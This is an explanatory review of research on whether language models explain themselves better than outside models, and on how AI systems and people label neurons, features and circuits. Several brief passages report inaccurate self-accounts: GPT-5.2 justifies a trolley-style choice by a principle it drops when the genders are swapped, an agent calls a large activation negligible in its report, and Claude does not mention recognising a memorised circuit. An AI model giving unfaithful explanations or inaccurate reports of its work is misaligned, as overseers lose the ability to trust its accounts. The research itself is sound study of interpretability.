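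Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning that many of these models write before they answer, which outsiders cannot see. The Gemma models do not write such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, though still statistically significant.

This comparison is also weaker than the trained one because the substitute explanations came from models that had reached the same answer as the target but had not learned from examples of its decisions. An outside model with thousands of such examples might have closed a gap of a few points.

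Relying on a model's own explanation is still risky, despite the average gains. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

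### A broader test finds no advantage

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the trained comparison on a much wider range of behaviour. They built an automated pipeline that searches a model's responses, mostly to real user conversations, for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in several ways and samples new responses to see which edits change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

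Each experiment of this kind yields a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B and an instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge such claims about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples for each pairing. When tested on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about each model, neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did.

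Before training, Qwen always said yes when asked whether its moral verdict on a story depended on the user's stated opinion. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it had not, even though its training had not targeted this task. Models can evidently learn a good deal about their own behaviour, but in the direct comparison an outside model learned as much from the same examples. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not trained on either target and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

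Karvonen and colleagues did not test any people, although a person could take the same test using the same conversations. Neither did Li and colleagues or Mayne and colleagues, whose explainers and predictors were all language models. These experiments can therefore show whether a model explains itself better than another model does, but not whether either explains it better than a person would.

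Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who found an advantage on the hint task with the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, an explainer may have to learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from any private information, and this takes longer when the behaviour is varied. The second suggestion fits poorly with the feature experiment, where the self-explainer's lead was greatest when data were scarce.

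The form of the questions may also matter. In the hint task, the target answers with a single letter, which a copy can work out in one step. But the pipeline's claims are about how often something happens across many long responses, and a copy that must answer yes or no immediately cannot generate those responses to check a claim.

### Earlier results on self-prediction

Binder and colleagues ran an early version of the trained comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024), but later descriptions of the results appear to conflict. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel write in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the study showed a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside model with the same information does. Karvonen and colleagues cite the study as finding no privileged access, but they refer only to its hint test, which used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Both accounts can be right if the advantage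 appeared for some kinds of behaviour but not for hints.

Song and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). As Singh and colleagues describe it, a model's report about itself should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. One test case was sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. A model might correctly estimate its own temperature from how erratic its text is, but a second model could do the same by reading that text. Song and colleagues found that apparent successes can fail their standard.

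In some experiments, models have shown an advantage on questions about their behaviour as well as their internals. The hint task and the experiments of Mayne and colleagues both found an advantage on behaviour. The patching task concerns internals, but much of the advantage there remains without the activation. Self-explainers have done best on feature descriptions and on questions with short answers that a copy can reproduce. They have shown no advantage on varied, open-ended behaviour or where the relevant evidence is visible in the text. Binder and colleagues' null result for hints is an exception to this pattern.

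### Whether the advantage is introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Introspection in their strong sense requires a model to have a representation about its own representations, such as one that marks an answer as a guess. Merely using internal states is not enough, since a language model does that when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody regards this as introspection.

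Accurate reports cannot settle the matter either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could reliably detect tampering without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

Singh and colleagues also showed that some apparent evidence of introspection fails the first requirement. In one earlier experiment, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its internal states. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the representations of the input words before any layer of the model had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model, so success did not require access to later states.

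Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) added concepts to the activations of Claude models and found that the models could sometimes detect the change. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tried this on open models and added a condition that changed only the prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B could detect the altered activations, but it often reported tampering in the new condition too. When it had the option of attributing the change to the prompt, it performed near chance. This suggests that it could detect something unusual but could not distinguish a change in its activations from a change in the prompt.

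The argument offers a less striking explanation of the self-advantage in Li and colleagues' work. A copy of the target uses the same internal format as the target, so a direction that stands for cities in one also stands for cities in the other. An outside model first has to learn to translate between its own format and the target's. This would explain why Llama-3-8B, a sibling of the target, did as well as the target, and why a better mapping between formats helped the 70-billion-parameter model. If the copy had been observing itself, Llama-3-8B should have done worse, because it could observe only its own states.

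None of this makes the copy's descriptions less accurate. Someone who needs labels for a million features cares whether the labels are correct and how much training they require, and a shared format helps with both. The objection applies to using the success of trained explainers as evidence that ordinary models describe themselves reliably.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and asked each whether anything had changed. The pooled probability that a model's report ranked an altered run above an unaltered one was 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. In the two models that Ferrara examined most closely, a simple classifier reading the activations detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was available. A model trained for the task detected it almost perfectly.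 In these experiments, then, an outside classifier detected changes to a model's internal state better than the model could report them without such training.

Training a model to report its own activations can teach it to estimate them from other signals that normally accompany them, a problem Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call causal bypass. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, they trained models to report the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed the activation, many reports did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers.

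They largely solved this by also replacing the value during training and requiring the model to report the new one. The resulting models were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers they had not been trained on. For practical use, whether the explainer relies on the state itself matters more than whether the process counts as introspection. An explainer that relies on what usually accompanies a state is likely to fail when the two don't occur together, which may be just when someone needs the explanation.

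### Starting an explainer from the target's weights

Developers of activation verbalizers must choose which model to train. Natural language autoencoders, for example, start from copies of the target. The feature experiment supports this choice when training examples are scarce or when the explainer will be used on kinds of activation that were not in its training data.

A model's advantage in explaining itself seems to be smaller when the training data are plentiful and resemble the eventual task. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found only a slight advantage for copies of the model being explained, and it trained its readers on a large number of real activations. The Qwen explainer that did so badly on whole activations had trained only on features. The two results are consistent if a copy helps mostly because it doesn't have to learn to translate another model's activations.

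An explainer that starts as a copy of its target also stops being an exact copy once it is trained. Li and colleagues trained only the explainer and kept the target fixed, so their self-explainers were, strictly speaking, explaining an earlier version of themselves. Tang and colleagues cite a finding by Guo and colleagues (2026) that such an explainer can come to report its own altered states, even though its training answers describe the original model. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this drift by penalising changes to the model's ordinary responses. The model's behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions about itself did not improve.

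The best starting point also depends on the purpose. A close relative of the target needs less training and is somewhat more accurate, but it is more likely to make the same mistakes as the target. With full training data, Qwen scored about six points lower than a copy of Llama on new features. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for a second opinion from a model with a different training history, provided that model has also been trained on the kind of activation it will read.

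## Scored explanations of neurons and features, by AI and by people

Researchers have several times compared how well AI systems and people label neurons and features. The task took its present form with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use versions of the paper's scoring method.

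### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe three steps:

1. Explain. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 on which a neuron is most active. GPT-4 reads these with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
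3. Score. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The table works through a sentence of five tokens with made-up numbers.

| Token | True activation | Simulated from "days of the week" | Simulated from "days and times of day" |
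|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| evening | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For "days of the week", the top of the fraction is 60 and the bottom is √(62 × 80), or about 70.4, so the score is 0.85. Most of the shortfall comes from "evening", which the second explanation corrects, raising the score to 0.99. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means that they are useless.

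GPT-4's explanations of most GPT-2 XL neurons scored close to 0. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151. OpenAI reported that explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, which means they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. It added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when the team explained larger models.

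The team also had contractors write explanations, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's were worse. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations raised the scores, as did using a more capable model to write them.

The scores were low partly because neurons are hard to explain. When the team searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, instead of using its neurons, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. The search adjusted each direction to raise the score itself, so 0.718 is inflated. But *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later found that features from sparse autoencoders are also much easier to interpret than neurons.

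### How a wrong explanation can score well

In the example above, the explanation "days, months and years" would have produced the same predictions as "days of the week", because the sentence contains no month or year. Both would score 0.85, even if the neuron ignored months and years. An explanation that is too broad scores lower only when the scoring texts include something it wrongly covers.

They seldom do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that the published scores used ten texts per neuron: five with the highest activations and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts exposes the mistake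 is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the mistake goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found the same weakness in scoring methods that need less compute, which ask a language model to pick out the texts on which a feature is active. It expects the problem to grow with larger sparse autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific. One remedy is to choose counterexamples that resemble the texts that activate the feature, such as texts about 2001 for a feature that supposedly tracks 2000.

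Another problem is that both the explanation and half of the scoring texts are based on the neuron's strongest activations, so an explanation can score well without describing what the neuron does the rest of the time. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most studies in which people rate explanations have the same problem.

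Relying on the top texts works worst for neurons with several meanings. If a neuron responds strongly to legal contracts and more weakly to recipes, the top 20 texts may all be contracts, and "legal contracts" will look like a complete explanation. If the top texts are mixed, the explanation has to be one of the meanings, a list, or a phrase vague enough to cover everything. OpenAI acknowledged that such neurons may have no short description.

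Even a label that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly describes only when the neuron is active, not what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

### A stricter test of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations for 300 neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and so should have been the strongest. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and nothing else.

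The researchers tested the two halves of the claim separately. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the passages fit the explanation. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

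The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56 out of 1. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

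Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, so nobody could have used the score to pick out the reliable ones among these high-scoring explanations. The correlation is weak partly because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is harder to detect in such a narrow range.

A second experiment used activation patching to test whether the neurons affected the model's answers. If certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues applied such swaps to tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. They chose the neurons in three ways: by the score of a matching explanation, at random, and by measuring which neurons were most active on the relevant words.

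On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons with explanations about numbers worked better than random choice, but still much worse than choosing by measured activity. The researchers never found a single neuron that could change an answer, so neurons are a poor unit for this test, and no labeller could have done well on it one neuron at a time. But the explanations were also flawed, because choosing by measured activity found much more useful groups of neurons in the same layers.

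These error rates are for GPT-4 in 2023, and later explainers may do better. The test is still useful, since it is much stricter than the usual score and could be applied to any labeller, human or AI.

### Functions with known answers

Researchers can also get around the weaknesses of the score by using components whose function they already know. The OpenAI team wrote a small set of "neuron puzzles", which are invented neurons with correct descriptions. FIND, the MIT benchmark of artificial functions, does the same on a larger scale, and the first agents got almost half of its functions wrong. An explanation that is too broad fails this test even if it fits every input the agent tried, because the researchers compare it with the function's real definition.

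SASC, a method from Microsoft Research and its collaborators (2023), was tested on an easier version of the task. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, each hidden function measured how closely a text matched a phrase such as "contains sarcasm", and a language model had to recover the phrase from the short passages with the highest values. It succeeded 88% of the time, and about 67% when the researchers restricted the available text or added a lot of noise. The passages came from the same dataset as the phrases, which probably helped.

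In 2024 the MIT group moved from artificial functions to real vision models with a new agent called MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. In MAIA, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received a set of tools and a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" It could look up the images that activated the neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, edit existing ones, and log its experiments. If the top images all showed dogs on grass, for instance, it could generate images of a dog on sand and an empty lawn, and measure the neuron's activation on each.

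The researchers compared MAIA with people who had the same instructions and tools, and with MILAN, an earlier method that writes a description in one step. They turned each description into 14 prompts for new images: seven that should activate the neuron strongly and seven unrelated ones. A language model then used each description to choose, from all 42 prompts for that neuron, the seven that should activate it most and the seven that should activate it least. A better description produces a larger difference between the neuron's activity on the two sets of images.

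They also built artificial neurons with known labels and asked people to judge the descriptions. The judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's, and marginally preferred them to those written by people. So by 2024, an agent could roughly match a person using the same tools, at least on neurons designed to have a clear answer, which real neurons often lack.

Newer systems have overtaken both projects. OpenMAIA (2025) rebuilt the agent with open-source models. By 2026, researchers were also using similar agents to study sparse autoencoder features in language models, with much stronger models running the experiments.

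### An agent that revises its labels

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents one such system. The system has two loops, one to find features and one to explain them, and a supervising agent decides which to run.

The discovery loop starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It collects groups of prompts, clusters them by the features they activate, and tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. The search is designed to return many candidates. For the Romance languages it returned 2,453, and a language model then screened them and kept 18.

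The explanation loop starts with a one-shot label that a language model wrote after seeing the top-activating texts. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar prompts that should not. It runs them through the target model, scores the label on seven measures, and revises the label to address the measures where it scored worst. If two labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports both, which is a sensible way to handle features with several meanings.

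The one-shot label for one feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised labels all described it as responding to informal French. The texts were about technology, but the first label did not mention that they were in French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the loop on features from Google's Gemma-2 models, with three models writing the labels. For each feature, they ranked the one-shot label against up to four revisions by the same model.

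| Model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked best | A revised label ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot labels. The table does not show this, because the one-shot label had up to four competitors. If all five labels were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%. Claude's revised labels ranked first for about 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's revisions ranked first less often than chance would predict, and its original label was more than twice as likely to win as its average revision. The chance figure would be lower if revisions of the same label tended to do well or badly together, so revision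 may still help. Comparing the first label directly with the final one would settle the question.

The ranking is also noisy, since it depends on a few prompts that the agent wrote itself. Two revised labels for the French feature had almost the same wording. On the prompts for one label, the feature was 2.53 standard deviations more active where the label predicted activity than where it didn't, but on the prompts for the other, it was 0.72 standard deviations less active.

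The discovery loop is better supported. The researchers ran it on a small model of Python code in which other researchers had already identified four neurons that deal with quotation marks. That earlier analysis took one person about a day. The loop found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the two it missed responds to single and double quotation marks alike, so a search for differences between the two kinds could not have found it.

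Revising a label with GPT-4o mini cost about $0.006 per feature and took three minutes, compared with $0.0002 and seven seconds for a one-shot label. Revising labels for a thousand features would cost only about six dollars, so cost is no obstacle if the revised labels are better.

### Searching 131,000 features

*SAEScientist-Bench* tests only the search, using ten current agents. Each agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, job advertisements or cats, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent can write up to 64 texts at a time and see either which features are most active on them or how active particular features are. It then submits a single feature. Each agent attempted all 20 tasks three times.

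The benchmark compares each submission with a reference feature, called the Expert, and averages three scores:

- Rank is 100 × 2r_E / (r_S + r_E), where r_S and r_E are the average positions of the submitted feature and the Expert when all features are ordered by their activity on texts that express the concept. Matching the Expert gives 100.
- Activation measures how well the feature separates these texts from others, including confusing ones such as English texts about the Portuguese language. Perfect separation gives 100 and guessing gives 0.
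- Steering depends on how strongly the output expresses the concept, as rated by GPT-4o, when the researchers steer the model with the feature. The score is the increase over the unmodified model or a random direction, whichever had the higher rating.

The table shows the Expert and a selection of the agents.

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
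| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The Expert is not a person doing the same task as the agents, so the 20-point gap between Kimi K3 and the Expert does not measure the difference between AI and people. At least one of the reference features was already a public example on Neuronpedia. The curators checked most of the others on the texts the benchmark later used for scoring, which the agents could not see. The Expert also gets 100 for Rank by definition.

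The gap in steering is harder to dismiss, because the benchmark measures steering on separate prompts. Still, the agents could only measure activations, so they could not test steering before they submitted a feature. The benchmark also reduced the steering strength for an agent's feature if the output became incoherent, but kept the Expert at a fixed strength.

The overall score can understate how useful a feature is for steering. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model into Portuguese slightly better than the Expert did (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature's average position was 643rd, compared with 13th for the Expert, so its Rank score was 4 and its overall score 64.

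The agents' records reveal more about their abilities than the comparison with the Expert does. Claude Opus 5 chose the Expert feature in 25 of its 60 attempts, and in another 27 it tested that feature but preferred a different one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 24 attempts, and in 21 others saw it among the search results but never tested it. These two agents therefore had more difficulty choosing a feature than finding good candidates among the 131,072 available.

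Some of their experiments were good. On the cat task, Opus 5 had a candidate feature that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It tried the feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that it was active on these too, and correctly rejected it because it detected the letters "cat". A labeller given only the feature's top-activating texts might well have called it a cat feature.

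In other cases, the agents ran the right experiment and misread the result. On the Portuguese task, Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted activated at 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and tested its candidate on a medical history with no symptoms. The activation was 70.25, which the agent dismissed as negligible in its report. A person reading the record could spot either mistake in seconds, which is a good reason to keep such records and check a sample of them.

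### AI and human labels for the same neurons

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce ran the most direct comparison of AI and human labels. Their system described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron, and the system kept the one from which a simulator best predicted the neuron's activations.

The researchers had four experts describe a few neurons and chose the highest-scoring expert, one of the paper's authors, to compare with the AI system. This expert described 100 random neurons, using the same examples that the AI system saw. The expert could check each description with the simulator and improve it, and made about three attempts per neuron. The researchers then scored the best descriptions from the expert and the AI system on new texts.

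| Simulator | AI descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the AI did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Without training for the task | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The simulator in the first row had learned from descriptions by a similar AI system, so it may have favoured the AI's style. The researchers therefore added the second simulator, an ordinary language model. With that simulator, the AI's lead was smaller but still statistically significant.

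The AI system also had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the person had three, and scores improve quickly with the first few extra attempts. Being able to make many attempts is a real advantage of AI systems, but it is different from seeing more in the same evidence. The scores are also sensitive to wording. For one neuron, the AI system and the person both wrote that it responds to terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, and gave a few examples. The AI's version scored 0.83 and the person's 0.74.

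The AI descriptions were much cheaper than the person's, at about $0.046 per neuron, including scoring. The person took 3.6 minutes per description. Describing the positive and negative activations of every neuron separately, as the AI system did, would take one person more than 27 working years.

Other comparisons also favour AI explanations, but the evidence is weaker. Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC's explanations of features in BERT, an early language model, scored higher than human ones. The scores came from SASC's own method, in which a language model writes texts to fit an explanation and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. People judged the explanations only in the MAIA experiment, where the AI's lead was marginal. However, *Beyond Top Activations* describes the usual crowdsourced ratings as noisy and often unreliable.

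The AI systems in these comparisons were all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 did worse than people in 2023, and a year later a much cheaper model, given extra training and many attempts, did slightly better than a capable person. AI labels are therefore a reasonable default for describing what a neuron's strongest examples have in common.

AI labellers have not been shown to be more accurate than people at the labels safety work needs, which must also hold for weak activations and near misses. None of these experiments tested human and AI labels for the same real neurons with a method like that of Huang and colleagues. Until someone does, the best-supported advantage of AI labellers is that they can label every neuron and feature, at roughly the standard of a person working quickly.

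## AI agents tested against circuits that people have already analysed

Explaining a circuit takes more than labelling a neuron or feature, because it requires identifying what each component contributes to a task and which components do the same job. People have analysed a few circuits in detail, so researchers can give an AI agent one of these circuits and compare the agent's explanation with the published one.

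The best-known example is the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the original analysis by Wang and colleagues (2022), some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this signal to steer later heads' attention away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

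### An agent on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues collected six circuit analyses done by people. Most of the components in these circuits are attention heads, and the rest are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
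| Greater-than: complete a war's end year with a later year than its start | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms: supply the last letter of "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects: recall the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking: recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

For each task, the agent received 20 example prompts and the list of components in the circuit, and only had to explain what each component does. It ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. One of its tools showed which tokens a head attends to. Another, the logit lens, converts a component's output into probabilities for the next word to show which words it favours. The agent could also run activation patching and look up the position of each token in a prompt.

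For example, when the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, it first noticed that the head attended strongly to whichever person was not giving anything. To find out whether giving mattered, it wrote sentences in which people talked or listened to each other. It also reversed the order of the names, added a third person and tried non-human names. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and promotes that name as the next word. This is close to the published description but narrower. The agent also remarked that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", although none of its experiments had tested this.

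Once every component had a description, Claude clustered components with similar functions without running further experiments. Haklay and colleagues repeated the component analysis three times and the clustering five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

GPT-5, acting as the judge, matched each of the agent's component descriptions to the published group it fit best, and the score was the share of components matched to the right group. It scored the descriptions of whole clusters in a similar way. The third score did not use a judge. It was calculated by pairing the agent's clusters with the published ones to get the most overlap, then counting how many components were in the matching published cluster. The judge had at most seven descriptions to choose from, and only two for the greater-than task, so a description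 could count as correct and still be wrong in its details.

For comparison, a one-shot version of the system gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results from all the tools on ten prompts. Claude had to describe each component from these results alone, much as a labeller describes a neuron. Both versions came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot version, so choosing its own experiments did not clearly improve its agreement with the experts.

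### Why agreement is hard to interpret

The result could mean that the extra experiments were useless, or that agreement with the experts is a poor measure of what the experiments added. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the measure.

The published descriptions are sometimes doubtful. The agent's experiments were the first to cast doubt on the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M, which turned out to attend most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

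The researchers found a similar problem in the entity-tracking circuit, where the original paper describes 40 heads as "value fetchers" that retrieve the object in the requested box. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in over half the cases, and one did so in 2%. Five usually attended most to a wrong object from the prompt. The label may still suit the group, but an agent that accurately described one of these heads could lose marks.

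The published circuits may also list the wrong components. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and checking whether the model's output stays roughly the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that this test can rank a worse circuit above a better one, because replacing the outside signals changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. Haklay and colleagues took the published lists of components as given, so their agent would have inherited any such errors.

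Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. The agent tested whether its hypotheses held on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot system could not do. If both wrote "copies the recipient's name", they got the same mark, even though a researcher would have more reason to trust the agent's answer when its experiments were sound.

The model may also have known the answers already. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. In the answer printed in their paper, it listed 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number in the right groups, along with two extra entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

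This would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. Both systems also made mistakes on the circuit, even though the model behind them could recite most of it. Imperfect scores and new wording therefore do not rule out memorisation.

A model can guess a circuit well without having memorised it. When asked repeatedly about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude always said it did not know the published findings. It then often proposed a mechanism much like the published one, in which some heads link each object to its box, others look up the requested box, and late heads copy the object to the end. Few tasks have published circuits, and the same kinds of head recur in them, so there are not many plausible answers.

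### Shuffling the evidence

To separate memory from reasoning on the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the agent's experimental results. They shuffled each result, for instance by reassigning the logit lens probabilities to random words, and gave the agent a mixture:

reported result = (1 − a) × true result + a × shuffled result

The agent receives accurate information at a = 0 and only noise at a = 1. An agent relying only on memory should score the same at every setting. The accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot system changed little up to a = 0.7, then fell sharply.

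The fall shows that the descriptions depended on the evidence, so memory alone cannot explain the scores, but the agent may still have needed memory to find the right descriptions. It had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed the shuffled results even when it could have recalled the truth. Memory could also help with unshuffled results, since a name mover is easier to recognise when the agent already knows that the circuit contains several.

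The researchers acknowledge that the flat stretch up to 0.7 is ambiguous. Memory may have made up for the noise, or the true pattern may still have been visible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At a = 0.7, the agent sees about 0.27 for "Mary" and 0.63 for some random word. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the random word keeps changing while the correct name appears every time, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. At a = 0.9, the correct name falls to about 0.09, which is much easier to overlook.

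### Judging clusters without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human answers. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (the KQ circuit) and another that determines what information it passes on (the OV circuit). If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model.

For every pair of heads in a task, the researchers swapped each set of weights separately and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed over 40 examples. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

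distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

A good clustering puts heads close to others in their own cluster and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

silhouette = (distance to nearest other cluster − distance within own cluster) / the larger of the two

Both distances are averages. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another cluster than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads and leaves out the greater-than task, whose attention heads all belong to one published group.

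| Task | Random clusters | Expert clusters | Agent, average (best) | One-shot, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

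The AI clusters were better than random on every task. On average, they came close to the expert clusters for coloured objects, and the agent's clusters also came close for Pythia. They were far behind on entity tracking, the largest circuit. The best runs sometimes beat the experts, but using the same score to pick the best of fifteen attempts favours lucky ones. The expert scores are also low, so either the published groups are loose or the distance is a crude measure of function.

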